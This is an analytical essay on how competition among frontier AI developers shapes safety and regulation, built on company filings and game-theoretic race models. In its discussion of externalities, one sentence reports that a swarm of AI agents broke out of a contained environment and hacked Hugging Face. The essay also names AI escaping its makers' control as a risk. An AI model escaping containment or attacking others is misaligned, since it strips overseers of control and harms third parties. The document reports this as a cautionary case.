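# Competitive pressure in AI development and the demand for regulation

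## What the conflict is and how it can be tested

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models of its time. In late 2026 the leaders are the American companies Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, and Elon Musk's xAI. Martin treats these four as the top companies in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Meta and several Chinese developers compete with them.

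AI companies all work under competitive pressure, meaning that each expects to lose customers, investors, staff or its technical lead if it moves more slowly than its rivals. At the same time, many researchers, lawmakers and members of the public want AI's risks controlled, including cyberattacks and biological weapons made with AI's help, and AI systems that escape their makers' control. In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies also called for slower progress. The dispute is over whether firms can control such risks while racing, or developing as fast as possible, or whether control requires pacing, a deliberate slowing so that safety work can keep up.

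### Why speed pays

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1,382 million in July to September 2025 to $16,956 million in the same months of 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, which covers the company's filing for a stock market listing. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* ties the rebound to demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products.

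Anthropic's and OpenAI's fortunes seem to move with the relative quality of their models. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's in practical use. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip and customers' worries about data retention. Better models were not the only thing drawing customers to OpenAI, which had also cut its prices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue then stayed flat for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

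AI companies can lose customers much faster than they can cut costs. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure, which Rijo says span two decades. That is some thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, points out that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. OpenAI is still far from profit, and its adjusted losses have widened, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. A firm in this position has to keep its models attractive to customers to pay for the computing power it has already ordered.

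Investors add to the pressure. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), and Anthropic is aiming for $1.4 trillion when it lists. Mills (2026) argues in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that both companies need a steady run of better models to justify such valuations, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the world will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. AI stocks fell in the week when the chief executives called for a slowdown. The companies also compete for scarce staff, offering leading researchers ever larger pay packages.

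### What people ask for

People who want AI's risks controlled ask for quite different measures, and a firm loses much more by agreeing to some than to others.

Companies give up the least when they make voluntary promises. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In September 2026, six AI firms signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding,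 according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Disclosure goes further by requiring the firm to publish its risk assessments, its incidents or its use of computing power, so that outsiders can hold it to what it publishes. In outside testing, a third-party evaluator tests a company's models or checks its safety practices. In September, Anthropic committed to giving such evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the commitment in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The evaluators' independence is disputed because some have close ties to the industry and draw on the same funders.

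A government that requires permission before a model's release can block that release. The United States has come close to this without a licensing law. According to *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026), an export restriction interrupted Anthropic's business for two weeks in mid-2026, until the company received limited permission to release its Mythos 5 model.

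Limits on the speed of AI development affect a company's plans the most. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sketches one version, in which companies log how their chips are used and publish the totals. In the paper's example, research to make models more capable uses 66% of a company's computing power without pacing and 20% with it, and serving customers uses 51% under pacing. The company keeps selling but gives up much of the work on its next model.

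A firm can take most of these steps by itself. Unilateral restraint is a firm's decision to slow down or add safeguards whatever its rivals do. A common rule is a requirement that binds every competitor at once, by law or by enforceable agreement. In the United States, people also disagree about who should make the rule, because states have passed their own AI laws and federal preemption would cancel them through a national law or order. The phrase "supports regulation" is therefore an imprecise description of a company's position. The company may favor disclosure requirements but oppose having to get permission, or it may want a weak national law in place of a strict state one.

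### Five links in the argument

The claim that competition undermines safety is really a chain of smaller claims, and each can be true or false separately:

1. Being first pays.
2. Safety work costs time or resources.
3. Part of the harm falls on others.
4. One firm's restraint does not bind its rivals.
5. Competition shapes what firms and governments will accept as law.

First-mover advantage is the extra profit or market share a company gains from being first. The advantage can be financial. When Anthropic filed to go public in June, analysts cited in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* argued that being first could be decisive, because investors might not have the appetite for two such large offerings at once. The advantage in winning customers is less clear. If customers can switch easily, being first brings little lasting benefit, and the pressure comes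 from the penalty for falling behind. First-mover advantage would be far larger if AI systems could build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, because a company could then use a small lead to gain a bigger one. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement.

The second link depends on what counts as safety work. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three kinds: progress in building new capabilities safely, evaluation of how risky a given step is, and restraint of capabilities when safety requires it. Restraint slows development by definition. The other two take staff and computing power but need not delay a release, and some of the work improves the product, because a model that ignores its instructions is both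 dangerous and less useful. The conflict arises when this work cannot keep up with capabilities. Anthropic concedes in its filing that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures.

An externality is a cost of a firm's action that falls on others, so the firm does not count it when deciding what to do. The usual example is a factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river, which harms people downstream. A small example involving AI occurred in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The direct victim was another company. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to pay for larger accidents. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*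 (Nolan, 2026) quotes this passage. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else.

The firm does bear part of the cost, through lawsuits, lost customers and damaged reputation, so the question is how much others bear. A firm's legal form can reduce that share a little. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock lower for that reason.

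The fourth link turns individual temptation into a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by carrying on. Fishing fleets face this problem when stocks are shrinking, since a boat that stays in harbour mostly leaves more fish for the others. Martin describes the AI companies in the same terms, with neither Anthropic nor OpenAI willing to slow down without some assurance about the other. A dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 followed the same pattern. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* recounts that OpenAI announced a deal hours later to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic lost a customer, and its refusal did not keep AI off those networks, although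 OpenAI says it shares many of the same concerns.

American competition law is an obstacle to the obvious remedy, an agreement among the firms themselves. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a joint pause could count as an agreement to restrict output, which courts treat with special suspicion. He adds that uncertainty about the law alone may deter cautious companies from trying.

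Governments also face competitive pressure. Kitson, citing CNBC, reports the worry that American restrictions on American developers may give Chinese ones an advantage, and Trump has given "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" as a reason not to slow the industry down. The worry depends on a factual premise that can be checked. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, which a slower pace of research would not by itself eliminate. If that is right, international rivalry leaves more room for regulation than the political debate suggests.

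The argument depends on every one of its steps. If safety work took no time or money, firms could race and be careful at once. If a developer had to bear all the harm it caused, it would have its own reasons to hold back, whatever its rivals did. And if restraint by one firm reliably led others to follow, the fourth step would be false and acting alone would be a sensible way to start.

### Two claims that people confuse

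People draw two similar-sounding conclusions from these links. One is that competition weakens unilateral restraint, and the other is that it makes firms oppose regulation. The first can be true even if the second is false, because a firm that would fall behind if it slowed down alone may want a rule that slows every firm. Under such a rule, it would slow down but keep its position relative to competitors.

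Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that publicly takes this position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and asks for legislation with five elements. The law would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also cap the speed of development so that AI does not come to improve itself without human involvement, and pace progress at the frontier more generally. The company has begun work on embedding evaluators without waiting for others. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not pace its own progress alone.

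Two readings are less flattering to the companies. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the companies had stalled any broad regulation for years. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said. The second reading is a suspicion of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape rules for their own benefit, for instance to shut out smaller rivals. Competition would lead firms to oppose rules in the first reading and to favour them in the second. Both can hold for the same company, if it resists the rules that would burden it most and backs those that would burden its rivals more.

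In practice, no rule affects every firm equally. A limit on the pace of research favors a company that is ahead over one trying to catch up, heavy paperwork burdens a small firm more than a large one, and an American law does not bind a developer in China. It therefore makes sense to ask which rule a firm supports, how widely it applies, and where the firm stood relative to its competitors when it took its position.

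### The case that safety sells

Some people doubt that there is much of a conflict. Customers want products they can trust, and skilled people want employers they can be proud of, so being careful may win a firm business. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Anthropic, the company best known for talking about AI's dangers, is also seeking a higher valuation than OpenAI's.

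The evidence is only suggestive. Amodei's account of recruitment is not independent, because he does the recruiting. Downloads in a week of heavy publicity may be a poor guide to the large business contracts that bring in much of the money, and Anthropic's valuation may reflect the quality of its coding models more than its conduct. The incentive also has a structural limit, because buyers reward safety that they can see and that protects them. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its records, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether that model could help a stranger make a pathogen, which is the harm the third link concerns. Amodei acknowledges a tension, since a company does most to raise others' standards when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field.

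### What each kind of evidence can settle

Formal models can show that a race to cut corners follows from certain assumptions, and which assumption the result depends on most, but not whether OpenAI or Google faces the payoffs in the model. Experiments are better for testing cause and effect, because a researcher can change one thing, such as how much players know about their rivals, and see how behavior changes. But the players have less at stake than a company does. A volunteer playing for a few dollars doesn't have a board or $895 billion in commitments, and an AI model in a simulated race has nothing of its own to lose.

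Other industries have decades of records involving real money and real accidents, but they are hard to compare with AI development. A plane crash is visible and happens at a known time, while a badly tested AI model may do no harm for months or may harm people who never learn the cause.

Company documents show what a firm promised and when it changed those promises. They are poor evidence of motive, because a firm that drops a safeguard and blames its rivals may be telling the truth or making an excuse. A prospectus lists even remote risks because a company that has warned its investors is harder to sue, so the warnings of catastrophe in Anthropic's filing are weaker evidence of the company's beliefs than they appear. A chief executive's essay may be written partly to persuade recruits and lawmakers. Actions that cost a company money, for example by losing it a contract or delaying a release,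 deserve more weight than either kind of document.

Surveys record what people say they want, usually without asking what they would give up for it, and a majority for "regulation" may disappear once the question specifies permission before release. The record of lawmaking includes these tradeoffs, since a company must take a position on an actual text. It is most relevant to the claim that firms oppose rules, although much lobbying happens in private and a bill can fail for reasons unrelated to the companies. The attempt at a joint slowdown in autumn 2026 is the closest to a direct test, because the firms themselves face the choice. But it is a single episode, only a few months old, and most of the testimony about it comes from people with a stake in how it ends.

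## Models in which no firm can afford to slow down alone

Firms can end up in a dangerous race even if they all understand the danger and would rather avoid it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how this happens. A game with two firms and made-up numbers can show the main idea.

### A game with two firms

Two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each either races or goes slowly. A disaster would leave both with nothing. The chance of one is 5% if both go slowly, 20% if one races and 35% if both race. Firms that move at the same speed have equal chances of winning, but a firm that races alone takes the whole prize. A firm's expected payoff is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by its expected share of the prize.

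| | Firm B paces | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A paces** | 47.5 each | A expects 0, B expects 80 |
| **Firm A races** | A expects 80, B expects 0 | 32.5 each |

Firm A does better by racing, whatever firm B does. If B paces, A expects 80 by racing and 47.5 by pacing. If B races, A expects 32.5 by racing and nothing by pacing. B faces the same choice, so both race, and each expects 15 less than if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to pace would not help, because each firm would still earn more by breaking its promise.

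A fine can change the outcome. Racing is worth 32.5 more than pacing in both columns of the table, so a firm will pace if its expected fine for racing is more than 32.5, whatever it thinks its rival will do. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a regulator that catches half of the firms that race would need to charge more than 65.

A smaller first-mover advantage can also remove the dilemma. Suppose a lone racer wins only part of the market and its slower rival keeps the rest. Racing alone is then worthwhile only if 80 times the racer's share exceeds 47.5, which requires a share above about 59.4%. The same cutoff applies if the rival also races. At a share of 55%, a lone racer would expect only 44, so both firms would pace without a regulator.

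Greater danger can also end the dilemma. If a lone racer would cause a disaster more than 52.5% of the time, its expected payoff would be below 47.5, and it would do better to pace if its rival did. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly argues that a pact can be stable once both sides take the risk seriously enough. Each side would still race if it expected the other to, so they would need a way to check on each other.

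### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this kind, developed at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing one.

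A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff depends on "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety slightly will win more often, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when these two effects balance. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, this happens at a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is enmity and μ is the width of the range over which capability varies. A wide range makes teams safer because cutting safety then rarely changes who wins.

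Adding teams makes the race more dangerous. When μ is 2 and enmity is 1, the formula predicts that two teams will choose full safety, while five teams will choose a safety level of 0.4, which carries a 60% risk of disaster. Each of the five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

More surprisingly, information also increases the risk. For the same two teams, the risk rises from zero to 33% if each learns its own capability, and to 42% if each also learns its rival's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut safety to improve its chances, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the rule that more teams increase the risk. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk, because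 a weak team that cut safety is then less likely to win.

The finding about information depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck, so that a competitor with a lower score could still win. They found that public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead largely decides who wins. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because competitors that discover they are far apart compete less. Frontier developers' knowledge of each other's capabilities is somewhere between public and private, since they can test each other's released models but not the ones still in development.

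### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

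They also find that, above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

In the two-firm game, both firms also race despite expecting to lose by it, if each firm loses 100 in a disaster instead of being left with nothing. Each expects to lose 2.5 if both race, but a firm that paces while the other races expects to lose 20, because it has a 20% chance of suffering the disaster and no chance of the prize.

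The model supports the idea that a firm may race and still want a common rule that would let it slow down, as Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy. A company that asks for rules while racing is therefore not necessarily hypocritical, though the model doesn't show that any particular company wants rules for this reason.

In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources may reduce the risk, because firms can do more safety work alongside development. A cap on computing power could therefore increase that risk in a concentrated industry.

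Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the potential catastrophe doesn't affect a firm's decision to deploy. If a rival is about to deploy anyway, the firm bears the same potential loss whether it deploys first or second, so only the prize for being first affects its choice. Tan calls the conditions in which firms deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region" and finds that this region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

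The cancellation works only if a firm believes its own choice won't change the risk. In the two-firm game, each firm that races adds 15 percentage points to the chance of disaster, so a large enough loss deters it. Both firms race at an expected loss if each would lose between about 93 and 217 in a disaster, but above 217 each would pace whatever the other did. How far Tan's conclusion applies to AI companies therefore depends on whether they think holding back would make the world safer. As remedies, Tan proposes making firms liable for unsafe deployment, which resembles the fine in the two-firm game, and spreading the winnings, which resembles the shared prize.

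Making firms bear the harm they cause may not be enough, however. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which a disaster ruins only the firms that ignored safety. Suppose the race is short, every firm competes with every other, and skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast. The paper's formulas imply that firms tend to choose safety without regulation only if skipping it leads to disaster more than about 78% of the time. Between 33% and 78%, firms tend to skip precautions even though they would do better as a group by taking them. Below 33%, they do better as a group by skipping them.

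### How much faster firms go when they race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate the size of the effect. The paper models three firms during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers.

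The model represents risk as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur if none has happened yet. Part of the risk comes from using an AI system of a given capability, and it accumulates every month. The rest comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accumulates with each advance in capability. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers both. The hazard is (h + kv)e^(−S), where h and k measure the two dangers at the current level of capability, v is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge.

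In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower firm reaches each stage with more knowledge but spends longer there, so delay helps only if the extra knowledge reduces the danger more than the extra time adds to it. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months.

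The firms also compete for a commercial prize, which makes up half of the industry's value at the end of the period. If they avoid catastrophe, they divide the other half equally. Arriving early improves a firm's chance of winning the prize. A firm one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

Gan then asks how much safety a month's delay must buy before anyone would accept it. Under a common rule, all three firms slow down together and nobody loses ground. The only cost is waiting longer for the payoff, so the rule would accept a month's delay that cut the total hazard by as little as 0.25 percentage points. A firm deciding by itself demands a cut of about 8.3 points, or 33 times as much. The formula for its hurdle is:

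Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of firms, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, Nr is 0.75%, three times the discount rate, because a catastrophe would wipe out all three firms' stakes and each firm counts only its own. The contest for the prize accounts for the other 7.5%.

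In one model, racing firms spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would maximize their joint payoff, they spend 0.06% on capability research, the period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 5.8%. Requiring every firm to spend 25% of its computing power on safety as well would lower the risk under the rule to 4.1%. If the firms kept racing, the same requirement would still leave a 53.6% risk, partly because they would respond to it by speeding up.

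Progress continues even with a research share of 0.06% because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which makes it almost 3,000 times as large after 69 months. Few governments would impose such a strict rule, and a milder one achieves much less. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

In Gan's model, as in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms make the race more dangerous. The risk is 53% with two firms and 81% with four. But Gan assumes that each additional firm has its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount among more firms.

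### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Racing firms go faster than the common rule would allow because they compete for the prize and because each ignores its rivals' losses, which are an externality. Gan measures the effect of the contest by replacing it with a lottery for the prize. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule.

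If Gan instead removes the externality first, by making each firm count all of the hazard its own research adds, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%. Removing the contest afterwards then closes only the last 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

The order of removal matters because the forces multiply each other. A firm that ignores two thirds of the harm gives three times as much weight, relative to the harm, to everything it gains from speed, including better odds of the prize. Removing either force also removes much of the other's effect, so whichever is removed first accounts for most of the reduction in danger. The 91% alone would be a misleading figure for the share of the danger that comes from competition.

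Gan's method also makes the contest look important. He assumed that racing firms spend half of their computing power on capability research, then chose the contest strength that would make them do so, rather than estimating it from data on how much arriving early is worth to an AI company. Impatience and the externality explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 points, so the contest had to account for the rest.

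### What one firm's restraint achieves

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three firms commits to a lower research share and the other two respond in their own best interest. Without restraint, each firm's research share is 50% and the risk is 75%.

| Research share of the firm that slows down | Rivals' research share | Risk if one firm slows down | Risk if a rule binds all three | Part of the rule's benefit achieved |
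|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A firm that almost stops improving its models on its own therefore lowers the risk, but by less than a third as much as if a rule held every firm to the same restraint. Most of the benefit comes directly from the firm that slows down. If its rivals stayed at 50%, Gan's formula would put the risk at about 61%, so their response lowers it by only about four more percentage points.

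A voluntary agreement among all three firms would not last in this model, because each could gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which leaves each firm free to choose its speed.

Gan finds that the race would also slow if every firm published its capability findings immediately, because a firm that sped up would bring its rivals forward too and so could not get ahead. In practice, firms publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish. Information makes races more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but there a team learns how far ahead its rival is, not how to catch up.

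### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan's results are calculations about a scenario, and he says they aren't estimates of the actual risk. The 18 months, the 75% and the three firms come from an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating AI development. The example also includes a 40% risk under strict regulation, which Gan uses to set how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. The group offered these figures "for the sake of example" and described itself as "highly uncertain" about how fast AI would advance and how hard it would be to make safe. Gan himself assumed the value of the prize and the share of computing power that racing firms spend on research.

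Competition explains less of firms' speed if AI is less dangerous, because firms then have less reason to slow down. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk from 75% to 25%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. Removing the contest first then closes 69% of the gap, and the average over the two orders falls to 44%.

The calibration fails if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. Delay then adds so little safety that impatience and the externality alone push firms past the 50% research share, and no strength of contest can reproduce that share. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median risk estimates, 5% to 10%, fall below this limit. He argues that the risk in his model should be higher than these general estimates because it is conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

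The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. When the period is short and very dangerous, a firm avoids more exposure by hurrying through it, which offsets some of the benefit of delay. With a nine-month period, a firm whose rivals spend 50% would do better by either almost stopping or racing at the maximum of 95%. The calibration can fail in the same way if a year's pause would still leave a risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the hazard comes from having models in use.

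In the cases where these failures occur, the firms still race at 95% when Gan keeps the contest at its original strength. Racing is faster and more dangerous than the common rule in every case he reports, so that conclusion is much more robust than the figures of 18 and 69 months or the exact share he attributes to the contest.

### Whether rivals slow down too

The models differ on how rivals respond when one firm credibly slows down. In the two-firm game, the rival keeps racing, and its expected payoff rises from 32.5 to 80. But according to the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors find that competitors should also slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, and that this can leave every firm better off.

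Armstrong and colleagues don't study commitments, but their model supports a similar conclusion. They describe a "ratchet effect" in which teams keep reducing their safety precautions in response to each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on their model, also notes that when one firm cuts safety, its competitors are encouraged to do the same. The process should also work in reverse, at least between two bitter rivals, because if one becomes more careful, the other is more likely to win anyway and has more to lose from a disaster.

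Gan finds that when one firm drops back, the others may either slow down or speed up. They have a better chance of winning the prize and therefore more to protect, which is a reason to slow down. But they are also in a closer contest with each other, which is a reason to speed up. With three firms, a small step back by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each firm keeps without winning it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. Gan's own numbers are exactly at that threshold, so a small step back has no effect on the others, and only a large one makes them slow down. A more valuable prize therefore makes firms race harder, but it also makes them more inclined to slow down when a rival does.

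The models disagree partly because they give firms different options. Firms in the two-firm game have only two speeds, so they can't respond to a cautious rival by slowing down partway. Firms in Gan's model can choose any speed, but they must keep the same research share for the whole period and can't punish a rival that breaks its word. Other models let firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can make firms release a system too early, but can also make them hold back to learn from their rivals' experience. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and a leader may pause until safety research or its rival catches up.

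## Models in which competing firms still hold back

Two rivals may slow down out of self-interest, without a law or contract, if each can see what the other is doing and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh work out when this can happen between two firms that care only about their own profits.

### Two firms that watch each other

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard tends to grow with the leader's distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

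Until then, each unit of capability a firm adds raises its profit by α, and each unit its rival adds lowers that profit by a smaller amount, β. If the two advance together, each firm's profit therefore grows by α − β per unit.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. They can pace at speed g, which is safe, or race at speed 1. Racing makes their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but a disaster may end those profits. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing if:

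λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the actual, changing hazard does.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5, the effective hazard λ is 0.9 and the discount rate r is 3. If a unit of time is ten years, the firms discount future profits at 30% a year and face a hazard of 9% a year while they race. The right side of the condition is 0.5, which is less than the hazard, so pacing is more profitable. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 0.4 units, which equals four years of current profits. Racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), or about 0.345 units, which equals just under three and a half years.

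### Why firms may race anyway

The condition shows which outcome the firms would prefer, but neither can choose it alone. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy, and find three ranges.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Only racing |
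| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% a year | Only pacing |

Pacing becomes an equilibrium as soon as the hazard is high enough for pacing to give the firms a higher payoff than racing. Below that level, either firm can get at least the racing payoff by speeding up, whatever its rival does. Above it, if one firm pulls ahead, its rival races until it catches up, so the gain does not last.

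Racing remains an equilibrium up to a higher hazard because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. If both firms slow down, each gives up growth of α − β per unit of capability, while a leader that slows down alone gives up the full α. But in one case with the numbers above, a leader that paces until its rival catches up and then races ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout.

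In the middle range, an agreement to pace development could hold without fines, since each firm wants to keep it if the other does. But if the firms expect a race, they will race, and theory does not predict which expectation they will form.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If the threshold rose at 90% of top speed and the hazard were constant, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 1% and 2% a year. At 9%, only pacing would remain. Public funding for safety research could therefore make firms more willing to hold back, as well as making their systems safer.

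If the firms have already passed the threshold, holding back means stopping completely until safety catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. With a constant hazard of 9% a year, level firms would pause only if the wait were shorter than about 15 months; otherwise both would keep racing. The model also optimistically assumes that a completely safe speed exists and that both firms know what it is. If developers disagreed about the danger, each could believe its own speed was safe while the other saw it as racing.

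### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh represent unreleased AI models by adding a fixed delay before a capability becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm can then race in secret while its rival keeps pacing. When the rival notices, it races too, but by then the first firm has a lasting lead.

In the example, pacing survives a delay of up to about six years if the hazard is a constant 9% a year. If the hazard is 5.5% a year, just above the lower cutoff, that limit falls to about five months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay.

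Outside evaluators who track a company's internal models could shorten the delay, and the paper gives METR as an example. Anthropic's promise to give evaluators ongoing access would shorten it only if rivals learned how fast Anthropic was moving. An evaluator who had to keep that information secret might still find safety problems, but could not reassure a rival that Anthropic was holding back.

### Launching too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

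Choi and colleagues study the narrower decision of when to release a system that may be unsafe. Each of two firms can launch immediately or spend the first of two periods testing in private. A launch reveals whether the system is safe. An unsafe system causes an accident, and the firm pays damages and withdraws it. If the system is safe and the rival launches later, the early firm keeps more than half of the market.

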